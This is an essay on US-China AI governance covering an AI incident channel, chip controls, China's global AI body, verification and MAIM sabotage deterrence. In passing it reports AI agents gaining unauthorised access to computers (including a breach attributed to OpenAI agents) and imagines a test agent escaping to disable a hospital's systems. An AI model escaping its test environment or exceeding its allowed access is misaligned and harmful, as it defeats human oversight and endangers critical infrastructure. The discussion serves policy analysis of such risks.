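Chip controls may still come up in the talks. China's Commerce Ministry places the dialogue under the existing mechanism for trade consultations, and Bessent and He are also the lead trade negotiators. Officials who want to keep AI safety separate from the trade dispute will therefore have to do so in meetings run by the people responsible for both.

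### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department announced the rule on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November as planned.

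The next day Bessent announced a new understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways, first as requiring that humans always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as requiring that AI not be autonomous for "major military actions". An AI system that chose a target for a single drone on its own would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

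China's account of the meeting is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", without mentioning armed forces. The White House had not published its account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared shortly after the meeting. The evidence for the military pledge is therefore mainly Bessent's television interview, which is a weak basis for holding either army to it.

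The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the two sides met that day or, if they did, what they agreed. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

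### Exchange without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay small. Specialists from the relevant agencies would meet often and compare how they find and reduce a few dangers: AI that helps with cyberattacks or with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. They might compare methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or of keeping a model inside a secure environment.

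Neither side would make concessions in exchange for the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. If Chinese officials described a good test for bioweapons knowledge, the United States could adopt it because it worked, whether or not China adopted an American test. Neither government would need to verify the other's compliance, since neither would have promised anything. The two governments might later agree on red lines or limits on releases, but only after such exchanges had restored some trust.

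MacCarthy and Schonander use the same reasoning to keep several subjects off the agenda. They reject a trade in which China would get better chips in return for restricting its open models, which anyone can download. Chinese developers rely on those models to spread their technology, and Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold China back in the name of safety. They also exclude Chinese access to the strongest American models, which they consider politically impossible in Washington. Export controls would go to a separate forum, if governments discussed them at all.

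People who disagree about chip controls still support keeping them out of safety talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the United States to tighten the controls and keep the largest possible lead, but he also wants safety talks that do not cover them. Unlike MacCarthy and Schonander, he hopes the talks will produce some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. A Chinese official who heard both proposals might reasonably suspect that the technical exchange was the first step towards McGuire's plan.

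The United States can decline to discuss chips, but it cannot stop China from raising them, as it found in Geneva. The Shenzhen summit offers slightly better evidence that safety talks can be kept separate from chip controls. HeadTopics reports that AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account, although Washington had tightened the controls three days earlier. So Beijing was willing to keep talking about AI safety despite at least one new restriction. But Xi had other reasons to attend a summit he was hosting, and a technical working group would be much easier to cancel.

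### An alarm for accidents

A warning channel requires even less of the two governments than an exchange of methods. Suppose an AI agent being tested at an American company escapes and disables the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese investigators trace the attack to the United States and have to decide whether it was deliberate. The US government could use the channel to explain promptly what had happened and how to stop the agent.

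For that message to get through, the company must first notice the escape and tell its own government. Officials must then judge the event serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing must receive the message and pass it to the people considering a response. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first need rules that make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

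Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, and Australia later said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would count under Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but each report may reveal what a country's unreleased models can do. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both sides can protect such information.

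Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders to be told quickly if either affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The channel seems most useful for accidents, and for attacks by criminals or terrorists whom both governments want to stop. A government that had ordered an attack would not report it truthfully, and might use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

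The Chinese analyst Liu Chong would replace fixed red lines with graded "risk changes and response levels". On such a scale, technical staff might exchange a routine note about an agent that left its test environment, call each other the same day if it entered a foreign network, and alert their leaders if it reached a nuclear warning system. Governments would not have to choose between ignoring a small breach and treating it as a violation, as they must with a single red line. They also would not have to settle in advance where that line goes, when nobody knows what the next models will do. But each side could understate its own accidents by choosing a lower grade.

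### Lessons from the Cold War

An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. War on the Rocks (2026) traces the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which Washington used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea reduced the risk of naval crises. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, whose work expanded to include cyber crises in 2013.

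The superpowers did all this while they were enemies, because they shared a wish to avoid a war neither had chosen. The United States and China have the same interest now. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between them in spring 2026, during the American military operation against Iran. Some language models have also leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

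China has been a less reliable partner on hotlines than the Soviet Union was. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to treat communication as a favour and withhold it when relations are bad, which is when an accident is most dangerous.

Regular meetings might make the habit of talking harder to break. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, urge the American and Chinese governments to get used to talking before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that talks can last if they are regular, narrow in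 scope and useful to both sides. The maritime talks also show the limits of this approach. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

### Building the tools before the agreement

None of these talks would let either country check what the other's data centres were doing. If a serious accident persuaded both governments to limit AI development, they might have to either rely on a promise they could not verify or wait years for engineers to build the tools to verify it.

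More than 1,100 employees of AI companies wanted to avoid that position. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories work for the companies that would have to slow down, so they are well placed to know how such limits might fail.

In their Institute for Progress report, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want verification tools built now so that an agreement is possible later. The case holds even for people who, like them, are unsure about pacing. Governments will have wasted some research money if they never sign an agreement, but if they want one and have no tools, they may lose the chance. The halt treaty and Amodei's plan both depend on verification, so the same work would serve either.

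The institute also wants a longer American lead, so it would not leave the chip controls as they are. Work on monitoring tools can go ahead under either policy, but the controls affect which tools will be useful. Equipment built into Nvidia's chips, for example, cannot monitor a Chinese data centre full of Huawei's. Beijing would also have good reason to suspect that an American monitoring device was built for spying, so Chinese engineers would have to examine the design and preferably help to write it. This joint work goes beyond the exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose, because it is meant to make binding limits possible.

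### Whether talk displaces agreement

Talks without enforcement do not restrain anyone. War on the Rocks acknowledges that the September arrangements have no means of verification, do not limit innovation and do not change the balance of power. A state can also abandon such arrangements with few consequences, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the 2011 Vienna Document called for.

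People who expect a catastrophe soon worry more that governments will point to the dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the problem. Trump has given them some reason to worry. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, and in Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

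The Cold War record does not suggest that small measures usually displace larger ones. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963. Less than two months later they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the first SALT agreements followed in 1972. The governments still wanted further agreements after they had the hotline, but this sequence does not prove that the hotline helped, because the Cuban missile crisis probably encouraged both the hotline and the test ban.

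Talks can displace a larger agreement only if one is within reach. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows at present. If he is right, cancelling the dialogue would not produce a treaty, and it would leave the two countries with no agreed way to explain an accident. Even Scher and colleagues include such steps in the early stages of their plan for a halt. They differ from MacCarthy and Schonander mainly in wanting governments to know from the start what comes next. The September texts give a date for one further exchange but mention no meeting after it.

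## China's proposal: universal membership and no technology restrictions

China's government takes part in the bilateral dialogue but does not want two countries to write the rules for everyone else. It argues that every state should have a say in AI governance, under the principles of the UN Charter, and that nobody should use safety as a reason to deny a country the technology. These principles would rule out both the American chip controls and Amodei's coalition. China might still accept a treaty that sets the same conditions for every state.

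### Beijing's principles

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the basic statement of this position, on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. Under the initiative, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The initiative also calls for human control over AI and tests graded by risk, so Beijing is not arguing against safety rules as such.

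Part of the case is that AI's dangers cross borders, so every country exposed to them should help set the rules. UN Secretary-General Guterres said much the same in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chinese officials also appeal to sovereignty. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in October that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje u jačanju kapaciteta*.

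Finally, Beijing distrusts the motives of a government that withholds chips for safety reasons while competing in the same market. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not one country's "solo performance", in the wording of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. At the conference he also criticised American chip restrictions, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

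American policy gives some support to this suspicion. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Six months later, the US government let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in exchange for a levy, without asking how Chinese developers would test the models they trained on those chips.

China would probably keep objecting to technology restrictions even if the chip controls were repealed, because it objected before they existed. In December 2021 it led a UN resolution on the peaceful uses of technology that was aimed at Western export controls in general. But China restricts technology too. Since 2020 its companies have needed a licence to export some recommendation algorithms. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals used in electronics, under which officials would have reviewed supplies for advanced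 chips and for AI with military uses. It suspended them a month later. China justifies such measures on national security grounds, as the United States does, so its objection is to controls that other countries impose on China and its partners.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 26 July 2025, China proposed an organisation to put these principles into practice (CGTN, 2026). China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Earlier that month Kazakhstan's AI ministry had counted up to 50 participating states, Kazinform reported, so some apparently chose not to sign then. Iran, Vietnam and Sudan were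 among those that signed later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 signatories. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the members of the European Union were not among the original signatories, and China is the only signatory whose companies train models near the frontier.

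Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. Its purposes under Article 2 are to make AI available to everyone, create a non-discriminatory environment for its development, narrow the gap between countries, and deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI. The organisation can match countries that need technology with countries that supply it, train officials and engineers, coordinate national rules and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source software.

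The functions Magliveras lists don't include inspecting data centres, licensing training runs or penalising members. Vesland, the imaginary country with 2,000 H100s, could join, pay its dues and vote without letting anyone into its data centre. Its neighbours would learn nothing new about how it was using the chips.

The organisation has a Secretariat and a Council on which all members sit. The Council tries to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend for a meeting to be held. If all 38 signatories joined, a meeting would need 26 members, and 18 of them could pass a decision. China would have one vote and no veto, whereas the draft treaty for a halt gives both China and the United States a veto over all important decisions.

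It is less clear whether a vote could bind members. Magliveras thinks the organisation might issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. But the power to "align and coordinate" national rules may not include the power to impose them, and a member that disliked a decision could leave on a year's notice.

Money could give China more influence than its vote does. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes. The organisation can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects. The Council has to approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes. Even so, China will have a large say in which projects go ahead because it provides the headquarters and probably much of the technology.

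The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date it took effect, but it is unclear which country, if any, was the third to ratify. Magliveras warns that an organisation with such a low threshold could start work with very few members.

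### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

China describes its organisation as a supplement to the United Nations, whose General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's risks, benefits and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss the report and compare policies, with companies and researchers also taking part. Neither body deals with military AI.

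China and the United States have treated these bodies very differently. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and many American allies. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, although the panel has two American and two Chinese experts. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

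Washington had not always taken this view. In March 2024 the Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. That July China led another, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Neither resolution was binding, so each country could support the other's without taking on any legal obligations.

The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Under its rules, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments are to work out any common understandings later, for the 2027 review of the UN's wider digital agreement. Magliveras concludes that the UN initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. China therefore gives up little by supporting the UN, because neither the Dialogue nor the scientific panel can require a Chinese company to do anything. American fears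 of global control are hard to justify for the same reason. The panel could still help a later treaty by bringing governments closer to agreement about the danger, since those that disagree about it are unlikely to accept the same limits.

### Why the access argument persuades

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain and worry more about being left behind. Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said in Shanghai that African countries should not merely use technology developed elsewhere or passively accept standards written without them. Her country is far from having its own modern data centres, specialised processors or large datasets, according to Africtelegraph's *Le Cameroun rejoint la WAICO, nouvelle organisation mondiale de l'IA*. Profit.kz reports that Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, compared AI to electricity and the internet and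 said states now compete for computing power and a part in writing the rules.

They also have recent experience of American restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries' chip imports. The November 2026 rule singled out five countries, three of which (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) had signed the Shanghai agreement four months earlier. A government in that position may like the principle that no single country should decide who gets chips, even if it doesn't trust Beijing.

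China can supply some of what these governments want, including cheap open models, but not yet many advanced chips. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua University said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that China's international work concentrates on open-source AI, infrastructure and training for developing countries. Africtelegraph notes that signing the agreement does not guarantee Cameroon any money, computing power or technology. China itself would gain most from an end to restrictions, since it has the companies, engineers and electricity to use the chips at once.

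### Rules at home

China's rules for its own AI companies are stricter than any it has proposed internationally. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The service must uphold "core socialist values". The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese rules. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

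These rules show that the Chinese state can examine models before release and keep a product off the market, two abilities an international regime would need from its members. But the system was designed mainly to control information. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of harmful output to test for, mostly forbidden political content, discrimination, and breaches of commercial or personal rights. The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally, which would include an AI that a developer uses to build its successor. A national safety framework, revised in September 2025, does cover loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance.

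China requires companies to get state approval before releasing a chatbot, and internationally it asks that each state be left to choose its own rules. These positions are consistent if the aim is to keep authority with national governments. They leave little room for an outside body that could tell Beijing its checks were inadequate.

### Chinese proposals for limits on frontier AI

Some Chinese scientists have backed much stricter limits on AI than their government has. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement in Beijing. Its signatories included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Xue Lan, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also set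 red lines against AI that seeks power, deceives its makers, helps to build weapons of mass destruction or carries out serious cyberattacks on its own.

To enforce these limits, governments would register training runs above a set amount of compute or level of capability. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its regulation. This closely resembles the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues and is hard to reconcile with a ban on all technology restrictions. At a later meeting in Venice, the group called for research into how states could verify one another's safety claims.

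The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for developers in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that give early warning of a dangerous ability and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend work until it has reduced the risk. A developer would apply the framework to itself, so a rival country would still have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it had complied.

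Other scholars keep closer to official policy. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants the United States and China to name the departments responsible for AI incidents and agree which incidents each country must report. Zhou would add common rules "if possible". The proposals for red lines show that influential people in China take the loss of control over AI seriously and have thought about enforcement. They do not commit the government, which can let scientists discuss limits abroad without accepting any itself.

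### American and allied objections

American officials see China's offer of inclusion as a bid for influence. The 2025 Action Plan said that Chinese companies had tried to use international bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it made countering Chinese influence in those bodies a US policy goal. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The new organisation could extend China's influence to the UN. Magliveras expects that the UN's own AI bodies would find it difficult to ignore any binding rules the organisation wrote.

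European governments have less need for another AI rule-maker because the European Union already has the AI Act. They do not share the US government's hostility to the UN, so the United States and its allies have no common alternative to offer the states that signed in Shanghai.

Chinese officials respond that their organisation is open to every state and follows the UN Charter. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that they accused Washington of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry" after the United States accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. Open membership is a fair reply to the charge of exclusion, but it does not address the worry about surveillance, because a body that respects each member's "digital sovereignty" is unlikely to object to how a member watches its own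 citizens.

Washington has another reason to refuse. Lifting the chip controls on Beijing's terms would give Chinese developers the hardware immediately, without giving the United States a way to monitor how they used it.

### China's record with inspectors

China accepts foreign inspectors in some fields. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections, including visits to commercial chemical plants. It has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1989, and in 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force. But as a nuclear power, it chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and its weapons sites are excluded.

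China has refused scrutiny that it thought was aimed at it or would preserve another country's advantage. In 2020 it declined to join nuclear arms talks between the United States and Russia because its arsenal was much smaller than theirs. A year later it rejected a World Health Organization plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan as part of an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan.

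The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest existing model for a treaty that would meet both sides' stated demands. Nearly every state belongs, and all members have the same obligations. Members may not keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with each other that conflict with the convention, but they must refuse to sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, though none has ever done so. A similar AI treaty would give China equal treatment and access to chips, and would give the United States inspections.

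An agreement would also have to set the same ceiling for everyone, because China would probably respond to a limit that preserved the American lead as it did to the nuclear talks. Governments gave up chemical weapons when most of them no longer considered the weapons very useful in war, but Washington and Beijing both consider AI very useful.

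## The case against a global regime

The Trump administration opposes all such bodies in principle. Speaking for the White House in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He and his allies argue mainly from competition. They think an agreement would constrain the country that complied with it, give China the lead and protect the largest companies from challengers.

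A separate argument comes from people who fear a race to superintelligence almost as much as the treaty drafters do. They expect rival states to hold one another back by threatening sabotage. If these threats work at all, they would work before anyone signs a treaty.

### Rules made at home

Kratsios says AI governance must be local because it has to serve particular people. He thinks international schemes are either symbolic or sacrifice self-determination, and warns that officials who centralise power in the name of safety make "tyrannical control" more likely. He also cites nuclear power, which he thinks the world left largely unused for decades. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that Congress would make rules for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN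 Security Council*.

The worry about power applies most strongly to the most ambitious plans. A body that could locate every advanced chip, switch off data centres and question researchers would have more control over AI than any government has now, and no electorate could vote it out. Congress can repeal a bad American law by itself, but a mistaken limit under the draft halt treaty would stay in force until the United States and China both agreed to change it.

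The UN's present forum has no such powers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied to Kratsios in 2025 that regulation remains with sovereign states (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Kratsios is more concerned about where the talks might lead. He said in September that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" (Yeni Şafak, *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*).

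Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from AI disasters that start abroad. He could answer that a global body might not prevent them either, but his case would then rest on the weakness of global oversight.

### An agreement that only one side keeps

President Trump made the competitive argument on 14 September, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in posts quoted by Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*. He added that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

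The better argument behind the slogan is that an agreement between the two countries to stop large training runs would constrain the United States more than China, unless inspectors could reliably detect cheating. An American company that broke the agreement would risk exposure by its staff, the press and the courts, while a Chinese project that broke it with Beijing's approval would have much less to fear from any of them.

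Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds its own successors supplied some of the evidence for this view. Gordon Goldstein (2026) reviews the obstacles the company admits in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nuclear verification took decades to build, and there may not be that much time for AI. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly kept working during a pause could take the lead. The checks would have to cover every serious developer in the world, and the pause would need chipmakers' help. Goldstein adds that China probably won't take part, an obstacle Anthropic left out. He thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American advantage.

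Opponents of a regime can use all these points, but Goldstein thinks a collective effort may be essential even if it is unlikely to succeed.

Others dispute the premises. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says it is a misunderstanding to assume China would keep going if the United States slowed down. The American government has never offered to slow down, so nobody knows what China would do. Lawfare questions whether finishing first would matter for long, because weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and software is easier to copy. If so, a country that broke an agreement would gain only a temporary advantage, and one that kept it would lose less by waiting.

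The competitive argument is also much weaker against narrow agreements, such as the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons that Amodei suggests, because the United States would give up nothing it wanted even if China violated the agreement.

### Regulation as a barrier to competitors

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, distrusts the companies that ask for rules. After Amodei called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. In his post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he said that insisting on their preferred rules first would reveal a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to restrain it. He also alleged that METR is too entangled with Anthropic's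 investors and staff to be independent.

In August, Sacks called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He expected models to face similar queues while China pulled ahead.

*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, argues that testing could entrench the leading AI companies. An audit costs about the same for any company. If it cost $5 million, it would take a quarter of the budget of a start-up with $20 million, but a negligible share of Anthropic's. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, so it weighs more on large companies. The column cites as precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier.

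A global regime could make the problem worse. A start-up that cannot bear American rules can move abroad, but it would have nowhere to go if every country had the same rules.

Sacks's remedy has a gap. He urges the two leading companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he mocks them for wanting legal cover to make agreements with each other. Without an agreement, a company that slowed down could lose customers to the other. He also concedes that China has to be taken into account, which is Amodei's reason for refusing to slow down by more than America's lead over China.

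### Practice and principle in Washington

The administration's opposition to global AI governance is less absolute in practice than in its speeches. When Trump attacked calls for a slowdown in mid-September, AI governance was already expected to come up at his meeting with Xi ten days later, KPBS noted. The two governments then announced their dialogue. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that the White House opposed frameworks from international bodies but saw "potential benefits" in working with allies on some security threats. Later that month he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of the Pax Silica partnership. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes the declaration as an alternative to global rules, but it is still an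 attempt to get governments to take a common approach to AI.

The US government also intervenes in AI companies' business. According to Goldstein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified security concerns.

The administration seems to work on the principle that no outside body may bind the United States. This is compatible with a dialogue that either side can leave, and perhaps with a limited deal with Beijing. It fits less well with the complaint about unaccountable power, because a department that can withdraw a model without giving a reason is also not very accountable.

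### Export controls as permanent policy

If no agreement is coming, Washington has nothing to trade export controls for. People who make the competitive argument disagree about what the controls should achieve. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants action against chip smuggling and says the United States must keep a "decisive lead", according to AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*. On this view, the controls should last as long as the rivalry, and no Chinese promise about safety would justify lifting them.

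The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) thinks heavy-handed attempts to slow China down are likely to backfire. It wants the United States to win by inventing faster and persuading other countries to adopt American technology. Kratsios also wants friendly countries to adopt it. In New Delhi he praised the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put India in a second tier, and promoted a programme to export American chips and models.

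The administration has acted on both views, licensing H200 sales to China in January and restricting rented chips in November. Neither view covers when the controls should end. A government that wants them only until a treaty is ready has to make them work for some years, while one that wants them indefinitely has to keep adjusting them to each new chip and smuggling route, and eventually to whatever China's own factories can make.

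### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate or destroy its rivals, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each government can foresee this and therefore has less reason to rush. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

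Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has set thousands of AI systems to design their own successors, with no people involved. Beijing protests. If the work continues, Chinese hackers secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the data centre's power supply. As a last resort, China fires missiles at the building or threatens targets unrelated to AI. American officials who expected this would slow the project down or let China see the work. The United States would make the same threats against a Chinese project.

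Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that under MAIM a state acts beforehand, and that the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out. This can keep the peace only if a state sees the danger in time and can stop it, and the conflict stays limited.

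### Seeing the danger in time

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, according to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. MAIM's proposed red line is fully automated AI research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the institute behind the draft halt treaty, objects that this is the last possible moment to react. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A state could threaten sabotage to demand inspections, but it would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

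Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

A vague threat may deter an attack on a power grid because the attacker knows when it has attacked. AI research, however, can approach full automation without anyone deciding to cross a line. Developers such as Anthropic already rely on AI assistance in their research, and it is hard to say when a rival should conclude that assistance has become automation.

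### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Frontier data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that most AI companies have lax security. They add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MIRI expects such attacks to delay projects more than defeat them. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

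Delay may not deter a government that expects to win everything. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, observe that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Let *V* be the value of success, *C* the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily, and *p* the chance that sabotage works. A government that simply weighs gains against losses will go ahead if

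(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *C*, or *p* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*).

If *C* is close to zero, as the RAND objection implies, going ahead is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If *C* is a hundredth of *V*, sabotage must still succeed about 99 per cent of the time to deter. Cautious leaders might give up at lower odds, as MIRI allows. If they would not, the threatening state has to raise *C* by threatening to destroy things unrelated to AI.

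Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy can help even if it does not stop the project. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on defences and may choose less dangerous research methods. If it hardens its data centres and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn what it intends. They also doubt that any state would persist once its rivals responded. Their first point is persuasive, but it supports a weaker claim than the original paper's, since a slower race can still end in superintelligence.

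### The danger of escalation

There are some examples of sabotage without a wider war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, as well as Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, though those countries were already at war. None of those targets could have answered with a nuclear strike on the United States at the time, whereas China could.

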